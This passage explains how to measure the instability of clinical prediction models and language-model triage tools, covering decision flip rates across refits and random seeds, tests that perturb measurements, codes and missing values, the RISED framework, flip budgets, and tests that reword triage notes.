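Miller and Blume measure flips with their empirical decision flip rate, which is the share of all pairs of refitted models that disagree about one patient at a given cut-off. This measure doesn't treat any model as the original. Suppose that 70 of 100 refitted models would refer Mrs Berg and 30 would not. The 100 models form 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, of which 70 × 30 = 2,100 combine a model that would refer her with one that would not. Her flip rate is 2,100/4,950, or about 42%.

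If k of B models would refer the patient, the flip rate is 2k(B − k)/(B(B − 1)). With many models, this is almost the same as the formula for two noisy readings, 2q(1 − q), where q is the chance that a reading falls on one particular side of the cut-off. Miller and Blume describe the rate as running from 0 to 1, but with 100 models it cannot exceed 50.5%, which occurs when the models split evenly, so a flip rate of 42% is close to the worst possible result.

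The classification instability plot would show a different number for the same patient. If the deployed model refers Mrs Berg, 30% of the refitted models disagree with it, and if it does not, 70% disagree. A vendor should state which measure its report uses, since 30%, 42% and 70% can all describe the same set of models.

The number of refits limits how precise these figures can be. If 30% of all possible refits would turn a patient down, the share in a test will typically be off by about 3 percentage points with 200 refits and about 10 with 20. Twenty refits are therefore too few to judge individual patients, but may be enough for a rough average over thousands of them.

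### New patients or a new random seed

Miller and Blume used the flip rate to separate instability caused by the sample of patients in the training data from instability caused by the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the patients. They trained each kind of model 100 times on different samples, then 100 times on the same sample, changing only the seed. They did this with 500 and with 5,000 training patients, and scored the same 10,000 test patients each time.

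Their first experiment used simulated patients, whose true risks the researchers knew. The cut-off was about 0.53. The logistic regression had six adjustable numbers, and the larger neural network, with two hidden layers of units between input and output, had 33,841. With 500 training patients, their average accuracies were nevertheless almost equal, at 73.4% and 73.0%. For patients just below the cut-off, with true risks between 0.4 and 0.5, the table gives the width of the range containing the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks, followed by the flip rate:

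| What changed between refits | Logistic regression | Network with one hidden layer | Network with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of 500 patients | 26 points, 30% | 39 points, 37% | 49 points, 40% |
| Sample of 5,000 patients | 8 points, 10% | 13 points, 14% | 15 points, 16% |
| Seed only, same 500 patients | 0 points, 0% | 11 points, 8% | 14 points, 6% |
| Seed only, same 5,000 patients | 0 points, 0% | 7 points, 5% | 9 points, 7% |

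With 500 patients, the larger network's range was almost twice as wide as the regression's, but its flip rate was only a third higher, because decisions this close to the cut-off flip often under any model and the rate cannot go much above 50%. The difference is clearer further from the cut-off, at true risks between 0.3 and 0.4, where the flip rate was 3% for the regression and 13% for the larger network. The more flexible model therefore mainly widened the zone in which decisions flip.

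Miller and Blume's figures only partly support their conclusion that changing the seed can cause about as much variation as changing the training data. With 500 patients, the range from changing the seed was about 28% as wide as the range from new data for both networks. With 5,000 patients, it was 54% as wide for one network and 60% for the other, because adding patients had reduced the variation from sampling much more than the variation from the seed. Relative to sampling, the seed therefore matters most in large datasets, where developers may assume that they have solved the problem.

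The logistic regression did not depend on the seed because the software's fitting method always finds the same solution for the same data. Miller and Blume also fitted the regression with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of patients. With 5,000 patients, changing only the seed gave a range of 10.5 points, almost as wide as the 11.4 points from changing the patients. A developer could remove the variation from the seed by switching to the first method, but changing the patients would still give a range of about 8 points.

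A vendor can also fix the seed so that anyone who repeats the training gets the same model. This helps auditors, but the decisions still depend on which seed the vendor picked. A tester should ask for refits with different seeds even if the vendor always uses the same one.

### Wide ranges far from the cut-off

Miller and Blume repeated the experiment with the GUSTO-I patients and a cut-off of 0.07. The networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, but the ranges were widest for high-risk patients, far above the cut-off. Suppose one patient's refitted scores run from 0.25 to 0.60 and another's from 0.05 to 0.09. Only the second patient's decision can change, even though the first patient's range is almost nine times as wide.

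Part of the reason is that these models add up the evidence and convert the sum to a probability, and the same change in the sum moves a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 0. If refitting multiplies a patient's odds of dying by 1.5, a risk of 0.50 becomes 0.60, while a risk of 0.07 becomes 0.10. High-risk patients were also rare in GUSTO-I, so the models had little data on them.

A wide range above the cut-off is harmless only if the score is used solely to decide which side of the cut-off a patient falls on. A doctor who tells a family that the risk of death is 25%, when another refit would have given 60%, has passed on a very uncertain number. The range would also matter if the hospital used the scores to rank patients for intensive care. Wide ranges can also cross the cut-off, as they did for patients with a score of 0.20 in the 500-patient model. Because the range and the flip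 rate can give such different results, the tester needs both.

Similar accuracy means little in this experiment, because predicting that every patient will survive would be right for 93% of them.

### Changing the modelling method

An update can also replace the modelling method, which can change the decision for individual patients. In the deep-vein-thrombosis study by Yusufujiang and colleagues, the cut-off for further tests was a probability of 0.02. For one patient, ordinary logistic regression gave 0.011, a neural network gave 0.012, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave 0.00. Ridge regression, a version of logistic regression that pulls the predictors' weights towards zero, gave 0.028, and a fifth method gave 0.10. This patient would have had further tests under two of the five models. Another patient's estimates ranged much more widely, from 0.03 to 0.37, but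 all five were above the cut-off.

The two regressions used the same six predictors and had the same AUROC of 0.84. But ridge regression pulls the lowest scores up towards the average, so it left no patient below the cut-off of 0.02. Ordinary regression placed about a quarter of the 6,087 patients below it, judging by its published sensitivity and specificity. Switching from one method to the other would therefore change the decision for about one patient in four.

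Yusufujiang and colleagues also cite a study of heart-disease risk in which some patients scored between 9.5% and 10.5% on QRISK3, a calculator that British doctors use. For the same patients, a random forest estimated risks of 2.9% to 9.2%, and a neural network estimated 2.4% to 7.2%. British doctors may consider a statin at 10%, so some of these patients would have fallen below that threshold under either of the other models.

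These comparisons don't measure the instability of any single model. Some of the methods were so badly calibrated that a developer who checked would have rejected them. The results are most relevant to a hospital whose vendor announces a new model as an improvement, even though it has the same AUROC as the old one.

### Reordered lists of high-risk patients

Some years earlier, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) had tested how retraining changes a ranked list of patients. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, they used records from Stanford's hospitals to predict which patients would have an emergency admission within 30 days. They imagined a care manager who contacts the patients at the top of the list each month. They trained the same neural network ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compared the ten lists.

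The overlap between two lists was measured as the number of patients on both divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 30 that share 20 patients contain 40 different people, so their overlap is 0.5, and a third of the places on each list go to patients who aren't on the other. Shorter lists overlapped less, which is unfortunate because a care manager with little time needs a short list. The share of men and women on a list of 30 also varied by about 10 percentage points, or three places, between the ten networks.

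For all emergency admissions, two networks disagreed on the order of about 3% of all patient pairs, compared with 2% for two runs of logistic regression. For diabetes admissions, the networks disagreed on 21% and the logistic regressions on 5%. The diabetes models had about five million training examples, but only 701 were followed by an admission, compared with more than 100,000 in the model for all emergencies. A vendor that advertises millions of records should therefore also report how many contain the event the model predicts.

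### Only one model is ever deployed

A hospital might object that it uses one model, not 200. The objection is correct as long as that model stays in place and has no random element when it runs, because it then gives the same record the same score every day, and the alternatives are never used to score patients.

When a vendor updates its model, the decision about Mrs Berg may change. If 70% of equivalent models would refer her, there is a 42% chance that two successive versions reach different decisions. Over six versions, the chance of at least one change is 88% (1 − 0.7⁶ − 0.3⁶), though the real figure is lower because successive versions usually share much of their training data. The hospital can rerun past cases to find out how many decisions an update changed, then compare that number with how many change when the model is refitted on equivalent data. If refitting changes 4% of decisions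 and the update changed 5%, most of the changes may have nothing to do with new medical evidence. If the update changed 15%, something other than refitting caused the extra changes, and the vendor should be able to explain it.

Even without updates, the choice of that one model was partly arbitrary. The vendor could equally well have trained it on last year's patients or with another random seed, and Mrs Berg might then have received a different answer. All decision rules depend to some extent on their history, including those written by committees, but nobody can give Mrs Berg a reason for the seed, as a committee could for its rule.

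The refits are hypothetical alternatives, but the spread of their predictions also indicates roughly how large the deployed model's errors could be. If equally good refits give one patient risks ranging from 0.1 to 0.8, most of them must be far from the true risk, and there is no reason to think the deployed model is one of the closer ones. In Riley and Collins's simulations, unstable models also tended to be miscalibrated in new patients. A developer can check whether the model still helps patients on average by calculating the net benefit of each refit.

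### More data, simpler models and averaging

More training data is the most reliable remedy, but the improvement is slow. In the simulation, going from 500 to 5,000 patients reduced the range from 26 points to 8 for logistic regression and from 49 to 15 for the larger network. With ten times as many patients, both ranges shrank by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. The GUSTO-I results are similar. In models with seven predictors, about 54 times as many patients (40,830 instead of 752) cut the average gap between refitted and original scores to about one seventh, from 0.019 to 0.003. As a rough rule, halving the instability takes four times as many patients. Reducing the gap from 0.019 to 0.010 would take about 2,700 patients, including roughly 190 who died.

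Meeting a calculated minimum sample size does not guarantee stable decisions. The 752 patients were the minimum calculated for that model to estimate the average risk precisely and limit overfitting, which is when a model learns accidents of its training data. At that size, a refit could still give a patient who originally scored 0.40 a score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) points out that the usual sample size formulas make models meet their performance target on average, so any one model may have a poor chance of coming close to it.

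Researchers have only recently begun to calculate how many patients a developer needs to estimate individual risks precisely. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* is part of this work, and *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction* (2026) lists versions of the calculation for yes-or-no, time-to-event and continuous outcomes. A developer who is still recruiting can instead repeat the bootstrap as patients join until the plots are acceptable. If recruitment has ended and the model is still very unstable, *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* suggests that it may not be sensible to proceed with the model unless the developer can borrow information from other studies or use a more stable method.

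Simpler models need fewer patients to give stable scores. With the same 752 patients, the average gap was 0.044 for a random forest and 0.019 for a lasso regression, which drops weak predictors. A patient with an original score of 0.10 could get anything from 0 to 0.5 from a refitted forest. The forest's scores also needed recalibration, and holding back some patients for that purpose raised the average gap to 0.067, since fewer were left to train the forest. When Riley and Collins added 20 columns of random numbers to the seven real predictors, the lasso's average gap rose from 0.019 to 0.029, although the lasso is supposed to ignore such columns.

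The simplest model is not always best. Miller and Blume generated their simulated patients from a logistic equation, which favoured logistic regression, and a network may do better where the real pattern is more complicated. In the Stanford data, the networks had a higher AUROC than regression for all four kinds of admission, though the difference was sometimes small. If two models perform equally well at the cut-off, the more stable one is the better choice, as Miller and Blume also recommend. If the flexible model is clearly more accurate, the developer has to weigh the errors it prevents against the flips it adds.

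Averaging several models can sometimes avoid that choice. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues averaged the scores of ten networks and compared several such averages. The AUROC stayed at 0.911, but the share of patient pairs whose order changed between models fell from about 3% to 1%, which was lower than for logistic regression. The variation in the share of men and women on a list of 30 fell by half. However, the vendor has to train, store and run ten networks instead of one.

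This kind of averaging reduces only the variation due to the seed. For Miller and Blume's larger network with 500 training patients, averaging ten models would divide the range due to the seed by the square root of ten, from 14 points to about 4. But if the two sources of variation are independent, the total range over new samples of patients would fall only from 49 points to 47. With 5,000 patients, it would fall from 15 to 13. A developer can also average over models from bootstrap samples, as Riley and colleagues did for the man considering a biopsy. That accounts for sampling uncertainty, but the average would still change with a different group of patients. Random forests already average hundreds of trees built on resampled patients, yet with 752 patients they were less stable than a single regression.

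## Testing small changes in measurements, codes and missing values

Small differences in what a record contains are another source of score noise. A hospital or payer usually cannot retrain a vendor's model, but it can test for this noise. It takes real past cases, scores each one, alters it in a way that should not matter, scores it again and counts how many decisions change.

### The steps of the test

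1. List every input, with its unit, the system that supplies it and what the software does if it is blank.
2. Find out how much each input varies when nothing about the patient has changed.
3. Draw a sample of real cases, with extra cases from near the cut-off, and score each one twice without altering it.
4. Make altered copies with one change at a time, then a set that combines all the changes.
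5. Have clinicians check a sample of the copies.
6. Score the copies through the whole live system.
7. Report the flips by type of change, by distance from the cut-off and by patient group.

The unaltered pairs in step 3 are a control. If the two decisions in any of these pairs differ, the system has a random element, and the tester needs to know its size before attributing other flips to the changed inputs. The extra cases near the cut-off make the test more precise, but they distort the overall flip rate. Suppose 12% of an insurer's requests lie near the cut-off and 25% of those flip, compared with 1% of the rest. The true flip rate is 0.12 × 25% + 0.88 × 1%, or 3.9%. A sample of 300 near cases and 200 others would give 15.4% unless the tester weights the two groups by their real shares.

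Step 6 matters because rounding, unit conversion and filling in missing values often happen in other software before a record reaches the model. A vendor that tests only the model will miss any errors introduced there.

### How large the changes should be

The best guide to how large a change to test is a study in which people measured the same thing more than once. For example, *The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements* compared general practitioners' counts of acutely ill adults' breaths with a trusted reference. The mean difference was 0.27 breaths per minute, and the range meant to contain 95% of the differences ran from −5.7 to 6.3. If the differences follow a bell curve, that range is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is 12/3.92, or about 3 breaths per minute.

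Other studies compare two ordinary readings. Both contain an error, so the tester has to divide the standard deviation of the differences by 1.41 to get the standard deviation of the error in one reading. If that is 3, adding a random error of this size to the recorded value estimates how often the recorded decision differs from the one an exact count would give. To imitate a second nurse counting again, the tester should add an error with a standard deviation of 3 × 1.41, or 4.2, because the recorded value and the second count each contain an error.

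The size of the measurement error can also differ between patients. *Respiratory rates among rural Gambian children* used 2,311 pairs of repeated counts and gives the standard deviation of the differences as 2.54 for sick children and 1.13 for the others. But the limits of agreement in its text fit these figures with the groups swapped, so the study is better evidence that the error differs between groups than of which group has the larger error. A tester who applies one error size to everybody could underestimate how many decisions flip among the patients who are hardest to measure.

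A device's manufacturer may publish its measurement error, and *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) mentions medical devices with known variance. The paper also explains that ignoring errors in an input weakens its estimated relationship with the outcome. A model trained on careful research measurements will therefore tend to respond more strongly to a change in the input than one trained on ordinary ward data, so the ward's larger errors will tend to move its scores further than those of the ward-trained model.

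### A worked example with respiratory rate

Latten, Spek and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals*, asked 448 Dutch nurses, doctors and students to count the breaths of a healthy volunteer in five videos. He breathed at a constant rate in each. One use of the count is qSOFA, a short bedside check for patients at risk from sepsis, which gives a point for 22 breaths per minute or more. The table compares the share of counts that fell on the wrong side of 22 with the share that a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 would predict:

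| True rate | Counts on the wrong side of 22 | Bell-curve prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| 19 | 13.8% | 20% |
| 22 | 12.5% | 43% |
| 25 | 5.8% | 12% |
| 28 | 6.7% | 1.5% |

The bell curve predicts too many errors close to the cut-off and far too few farther away. People tended to count one to three breaths too many, which kept most counts of the 22-breath video above the cut-off. But a few counts were wildly wrong, and the answers ranged from 6 to 64. The general practitioners' counts follow the same pattern, with 85% within 2 breaths of the reference, compared with about 60% for a bell curve with the same standard deviation. A tester should therefore draw errors from a study's actual readings if available, or otherwise add a small share of large errors to the bell curve.

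Counting for a short time also adds rounding error. More than a third of the participants said they normally count for less than 30 seconds. A nurse who counts for 15 seconds and multiplies by four can record only multiples of four, so a true rate of 22 becomes 20 or 24, depending on when she starts counting.

Suppose a hospital's classifier calls a doctor immediately if a patient scores 0.20 or more, and near that cut-off each extra breath per minute adds 0.01 to the score. A counting error of 3 breaths per minute adds 0.03 of noise to the score, as in the insurer example. With the same density of scores, 4.8% of decisions would differ from those based on an exact count, and decisions based on two separate counts would differ for 6.8% of patients. To check this, the tester could make 20 copies of each of 1,000 past patients' records, with a different counting error in each copy, and score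 all 20,000.

The copies can reveal flips that the formula misses. A patient whose score is 0.065 above the cut-off drops below it only if the count is at least 7 breaths too low. The chance of that is 1.5% under the bell curve, but in the video with a rate of 28, 6.7% of the counts were that far out. If the classifier is a decision tree that splits at 22 breaths, the chance of taking the wrong branch can be read directly from the counts in the table.

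These figures cover only mistakes in counting. A real patient's breathing also changes from minute to minute, and some staff do not count. When the general practitioners estimated the rate by eye, they recognised only 43% of the patients taking 22 or more breaths a minute, against 86% when they counted. *Robust Non-Contact Monitoring of Respiratory Rate using a Depth Camera* cites a study of 79 nurses which found that charts quite often contained a rate that nobody had assessed. A test based on careful counts is therefore likely to be too favourable to the system.

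### Units, codes, database queries and blanks

Some changes have no natural size because the record is in either one form or another. For these, the tester has to make altered copies of the record using changes that occur at the hospital or payer.

Changing the units of a measurement should not change the score, except through rounding. American laboratories report blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre, while many others use millimoles per litre, which gives a number about 18 times smaller. A result of 127 becomes 7.0 after conversion and rounding, then 126 when another program converts it back. This will change a decision only if the model's score jumps between 126 and 127. If the software loses the unit label and reads 7.0 as milligrams per decilitre, the patient appears to have almost no glucose in the blood. A test near the cut-off can reveal the rounding problem, and a check that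 rejects impossible values can catch the lost label.

Replacing a diagnosis code with a coarser one sometimes removes information relevant to the decision. Shortening C56.1, cancer of the right ovary, to C56 removes only the side, which should not affect whether surgery is necessary. Replacing E11.22, type 2 diabetes with chronic kidney disease, with E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications, removes the kidney disease, so a changed decision could be correct. Even shortening C56.1 to C56 can cause errors if the model has a separate input for each code and C56 did not occur in the training data, because the software may then treat the patient as having no cancer diagnosis.

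Changes to a database query are the easiest to test because the tester doesn't have to simulate errors. Suppose a query marks patients as having heart failure if the diagnosis appears in the past 12 months, and a new version looks back 24 months. The tester runs both versions on the same 10,000 patients. If they disagree about 300 and the cut-off is fixed, only those 300 patients' decisions can change, and scoring them with both versions shows exactly how many do.

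When software fills in a coded field from a document, the software's settings can change the classifier's input. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) tested models that answer fixed questions about a report. One model gave the correct tumour stage for 49% of 200 reports when each request contained 25 questions, and for 85% when each contained two. Reversing or shuffling the answer options changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. So a vendor that put more questions into each request to save money could change many patients' recorded stage without anyone editing a report or retraining the classifier.

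To test missing values, the tester can take patients whose result is known, delete it and let the live system fill the gap as usual. The tester should then multiply the share of decisions that flip by the share of requests that really lack the value. If deleting the CA125 result flips 15% of decisions, and 2% of requests arrive without one, missing CA125 results flip the decision in about 0.3% of all requests. This assumes that patients with missing results resemble the others, which is often untrue. A doctor may skip a test because the patient seems well, or because the patient is too ill to wait for it. Deleting results from the kinds of patients who usually lack them gives a better estimate.

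### Whether an altered copy is still the same patient

An altered copy sometimes describes a patient who could not exist, or one who really should be treated differently, and a vendor can object to the test on those grounds. For example, a copy is inconsistent if it has a higher weight but the old body mass index, or an upper blood pressure reading below the lower one. If the software calculates some inputs from others, the tester should alter the original measurement and let the software recalculate the rest.

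Using measured error sizes deals with most of the objection, since two nurses do get different counts for the same patient. To deal with the rest, clinicians can compare pairs of records without seeing the scores, as with Mrs Berg's scans. If they accept all of 60 randomly chosen copies, the share of unsuitable ones is probably below 5%. They should also check a separate sample of copies that flipped, because excessive changes are more likely to flip a decision and so will be more common in that sample. If 5% of copies flip and clinicians judge 40 of 100 flipped copies to be clinically different, the corrected flip rate is 3%.

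Testers can avoid inventing values by using real repeat readings. Many emergency patients have their blood pressure taken twice a few minutes apart, and the tester can score the record once with each reading. However, some patients' condition will have changed between readings, and nurses may repeat a reading because the first one looked wrong.

### Flips that an average conceals

A single flip rate describes a test poorly because most cases are usually stable and a few are very unstable. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) found this in factories, where a manufacturer approves a part's dimension if its quality index reaches 1.33. Across 880 dimensions, the median flip rate was zero, but 7.8% flipped more than 20% of the time, mostly close to the cut-off. A medical report should likewise give separate flip rates for cases within, say,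 0.02 of the cut-off, from 0.02 to 0.05 away, and farther away. Flips far from the cut-off should be investigated first because they suggest a jump in the model's output or a fault in the data.

Reporting flip rates separately for each patient group can change whether a classifier passes a test. If 9,000 patients have a flip rate of 3% and 1,000 have a rate of 12%, the average is 3.9%, which would pass a limit of 5% even though the smaller group exceeds it. That group might be patients who breathe irregularly, or patients with old records that another hospital coded differently. Reporting upward and downward flips separately also shows whether a group mostly gains or loses care.

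Overall measures of accuracy can hide decisions that flip at a cut-off. *Bayesian Sequential Modeling of Time-to-Urination for Dynamic ED Triage* (2025) sensibly tested shifts of up to 5 or 10 minutes in a recorded time, but reported the effect as AUROC and similar measures. A rank correlation, which compares the order of patients before and after a change, can also hide flips. In one comparison of chest X-ray scores before and after averaging out irrelevant variables, *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.93, yet 14.8% of decisions changed at a cut-off of 0.5.

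### RISED and its 5% limit

The most complete published version of such a test is RISED, by Bellibatlu and colleagues. Two of its five parts count flips. The others cover differences between patient groups, agreement with clinical need, and speed and explanations. The first flip measure, the perturbation flip rate, is the share of patients whose decision changes after one kind of alteration to the inputs. The average of this rate over all the alterations is the perturbation sensitivity score. A model passes if the score's whole 95% confidence interval lies below 5%, fails if the whole interval lies above 5%, and is otherwise rated "inconclusive". The second flip measure is the threshold-shift flip rate described earlier, which counts the decisions that change when the cut-off is moved instead of the inputs.

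Bellibatlu and colleagues applied both to seven groups of patients, one of them synthetic:

| Patients and predicted condition | Cases tested | AUROC | Average flips from altered inputs | Largest change from moving the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, adverse event | 2,000 | 0.96 | 6.4% | 19.9% |
| UCI Heart Disease, 1989 | 61 | 0.87 | 7.8% | 34.4% |
| Diabetes 130, readmission, 1999–2008 | 19,899 | 0.64 | 0.04% | 49.1% |
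| NHIS survey 2024, heart disease | 1,950 | 0.84 | 1.1% | 22.5% |
| NHIS survey 2023, diabetes | 5,423 | 0.84 | 1.7% | 32.5% |
| NHANES survey 2021–2023, diabetes | 820 | 0.96 | 2.7% | 9.8% |
| BRFSS survey 2024, heart disease | 8,978 | 0.77 | 3.6% | 64.2% |

Only the synthetic group failed the input test. The heart-disease result was inconclusive because, with only 61 patients, the interval ran from 4.1% to 12.3%. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend using at least about 1,500 cases. With 1,500 cases, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points.

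Bellibatlu and colleagues altered the synthetic patients' data in four ways. Two alterations added random noise, at strengths of 5% and 10%, and two multiplied everyone's age by 1.05 or 1.06. The share of decisions that flipped ranged from 2.5% for an age change to 10.1% for the stronger noise, while every rank correlation stayed above 0.95. They conclude from these correlations that the instability was concentrated near the cut-off, but their other figures don't fit that conclusion well. Only 72 of the 2,000 patients (3.6%) scored within 0.05 of the 0.50 cut-off. If the input test used the same cut-off, the stronger noise flipped the decisions for about 202 patients, and at least 130 of them had scores further from the cut-off, which the noise must have moved by more than 0.05.

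The alterations can also be criticized as unrealistic. Multiplying age by 1.05 turns an 80-year-old into an 84-year-old, which describes a different patient instead of recording the same one differently. The noise was meant to approximate variation between laboratories, but its size was not based on repeat measurements. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the chosen alterations and describe random noise as a baseline. They recommend testing real changes of codes and units, which their published results do not yet include.

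Averaging over alterations also makes the limit easy to meet. If a vendor added four alterations that flipped no decisions, the synthetic score would fall from 6.4% to 3.2% and the model would pass. A hospital should ask for the flip rate of every alteration and judge the worst one separately.

In the diabetes data, the input test flipped an average of about 8 of 19,899 decisions (0.04%), but moving the cut-off changed up to 49.1%. Moving a cut-off further in one direction can only add changed decisions, so the largest change always comes at one end of the tested range, here 0.10 or 0.90. If the starting point was again 0.50, the likely explanation is that about half of the patients had a readmission score between 0.10 and 0.50 and hardly anyone scored near 0.50, so small input changes could flip very few decisions. A hospital that wanted to act on a readmission risk of 0.12 would have many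 more patients close to its cut-off and would learn very little from the 0.04% figure. Both tests need to start from the cut-off the hospital will use.

How far the cut-off moves matters as much as where it starts. Moving the cut-off for the synthetic patients to 0.10 changed 19.9% of decisions, but moving it by 0.05 changed only 2.0% or 1.6%, depending on the direction. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the BRFSS survey's 64.2% to the loss of predictors, because the 2024 questionnaire no longer asked about high blood pressure and cholesterol. That is plausible, but 21.1% of these respondents had heart disease, compared with 7.5% in the 2024 NHIS survey, and more disease alone would put more scores above 0.10.

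The comparison of model types is probably the most useful result for a buyer. On the same synthetic patients, boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, had an average flip rate of 6.4%, compared with 2.7% for logistic regression and 1.9% for a random forest. All three had an AUROC of about 0.96. Random forests were less stable than regression when Riley and Collins refitted them on other data, so a good result on one test does not remove the need for the other.

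RISED is a preprint, and no deployment team has validated it in practice. Its 5% limit is a convention, like the limits for a moved cut-off. The synthetic model fails at any limit from 2.5% to 5% and passes at 7.5%, but there is no evidence that patients go from safe to unsafe between these limits. A hospital can derive a better limit from the consequences of a flipped decision at its own cut-off.

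### The flip budget

Removing a piece of information shows how much a decision depends on it, which small alterations do not. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) measures this dependence with a flip budget, the number of groups of inputs that must go missing before the decision changes. Each group contains all the inputs derived from one original field, such as a diagnosis code. The software removes each group in turn by replacing it with a neutral value, usually the training average, and records how much support the decision loses. It then starts again from the full record and removes the groups cumulatively, the most damaging first, until the decision changes or it reaches a set limit.

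In an invented example, an insurer's model scores two requests at 0.98, well above the cut-off of 0.75. The first request drops to 0.60 without the specialist's letter, so its flip budget is 1. The second falls to 0.96 without its most important document, 0.91 without the top two, and 0.72 without the top three, so its flip budget is 3. The two requests would look equally safe if judged only by confidence score, the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer.

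With 30 groups and a limit of 10 removals, the procedure needs only 41 scorings per case and does not require access to the model's code. It can miss a smaller combination, because two groups may matter together even if neither matters much alone. In 2,048 cases where an exhaustive search was possible, the procedure found the true minimum 86.9% of the time and overestimated it 9.2% of the time. These shares add up to 96.1%, but they should add up to 100% because no search can find fewer groups than the minimum, so at least one of them must be slightly wrong.

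Cenacchi and colleagues tested whether measures of fragility could identify vulnerable predictions. They counted a prediction as vulnerable if it was confident, with a probability of at least 0.90, but changed or lost at least half its margin over the next-best answer when fields were randomly masked, dropped or made noisy. They ranked cases by a combination of the flip budget, how fast support fell and the effect of partial damage. Reviewing the 20% of cases ranked most fragile caught about 90% of the vulnerable ones (88.9% in the paper's text, 91.4% in its table), compared with 32% to 37% for confidence-type scores. The comparison included only confident predictions, which limits how well confidence can separate them. In a smaller test, the AUROC for finding vulnerable cases was 0.81 for the flip budget alone and 0.98 for the combination, while the best confidence-type score did no better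 than guessing.

The datasets covered subjects such as income, credit and electricity prices, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work on medical records. In a more realistic test, which used fields that were actually blank or marked unknown in the data, the combined score's AUROC fell to 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative. The choice of neutral value made little difference to the ranking in the main test, but a hospital should use the value its own software puts in a blank field.

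A low flip budget can be appropriate. One biopsy result can rightly decide whether a patient needs cancer surgery, and if the decision changes without it, the new decision may be correct given the remaining information. A high budget can mislead when two fields, such as a diagnosis code and a problem list, record the same fact. Removing one leaves the other in place, but an error in the original diagnosis would make both wrong. Cenacchi and colleagues suggest merging such fields into one group. A payer could then treat a budget of 1 as a reason to check that the decisive document is present and was read correctly before relying on a confident score.

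## Testing small changes of wording in language-model triage

A language model that triages patients reads a note or a conversation, so a tester has to vary the words as well as the measurements. Two nurses can describe the same cough differently, and patients' own messages vary even more. Rewording is harder to test than an error in a breathing rate, because there is no simple way to measure how much two sentences differ, and a rewrite may accidentally change a clinical fact. Many language models also give a level of urgency without a score, so the tester can't see how close a patient is to a different level.

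### The cut-off in a model that reports no score

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the cut-off applies to these probabilities. Suppose a hospital's software asks a model whether Mr Dahl, who has come in with a cough, needs a doctor immediately, and accepts only "yes" or "no". The software takes the more probable word, so the cut-off is 0.5, where the two are equally probable. If "yes" has a probability of 0.55 and "no" has 0.45, the answer is yes.

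Under the formula that derives a cut-off from benefits and harms, a cut-off of 0.5 means that a missed emergency is no worse than a false alarm. Few hospitals would weigh the two that way. If the software can read the model's probabilities, the hospital can set a lower cut-off, such as answering yes whenever the probability of "yes" is at least 0.10. However, this is the probability of the word "yes", and someone has to check its calibration before it is treated as the patient's risk.

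Converting the probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), helps measure the distance from the cut-off. At 0.5 the log-odds are 0, and at 0.55 they are 0.20. The score noise σ is the standard deviation of the log-odds across many rewrites of the same note. If the average log-odds are 0.20 and σ is 0.4, the chance that a rewrite gives the opposite answer is Q(0.20/0.4), or 31%.

Some vendors do not reveal token probabilities, and the probabilities are misleading when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Once the reasoning has concluded that Mr Dahl is in danger, the probability of "yes" is close to 1, although another run might have concluded "no". Testers can instead run the same note many times and count the answers. A triage tool put one written case in level 3 in 17 of 20 runs, which gives an estimated 85% chance of level 3, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

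The temperature setting affects these counts, because the software divides the log-odds by the temperature before it draws a word. At a temperature of 1, Mr Dahl's note gives "yes" in 55% of runs. At 0.1, the log-odds rise from 0.20 to 2.0 and "yes" appears in 88% of runs. The answers are more consistent across runs, but the note is as close to the cut-off as before, and the same small rewording could still reverse the more probable answer. A vendor that reports only repeat runs at a low temperature has therefore shown very little about how rewording affects the answers.

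### Rewrites, repeat runs and doctors

A test of wording needs these steps:

1. Take real notes, with extra ones from patients whose repeat runs disagree or whose two most probable levels are close.
2. Write several versions of each note that keep every clinical fact but change the vocabulary, order, tone or spelling.
3. Check that each version means the same as the original.
4. Run every version several times, including the original, with the settings the hospital will use.
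5. Ask doctors to judge the same versions, without letting any doctor see two versions of one case.
6. Compare the effect of wording on the model with its effect on the doctors.

The repeat runs in step 4 separate the effect of wording from chance. Suppose a model answers "emergency" with probability p on the original note and q on the rewrite. A run on the original and a run on the rewrite disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs on the same version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the original and 2q(1 − q) for the rewrite. Subtracting the average of these two same-version probabilities from the probability that the original and rewrite disagree leaves (p − q)². If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the two versions disagree 50% of the time. Chance accounts for 34 of those percentage points and the wording for the other 16.

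By the same formula, counting flips between single runs can miss a small effect. A rewrite that raises the share of emergency answers from 50% to 60% adds only 1 point to the disagreement, but it sends ten more of every hundred such patients to emergency care. Testers should compare the shares as well as the flips.

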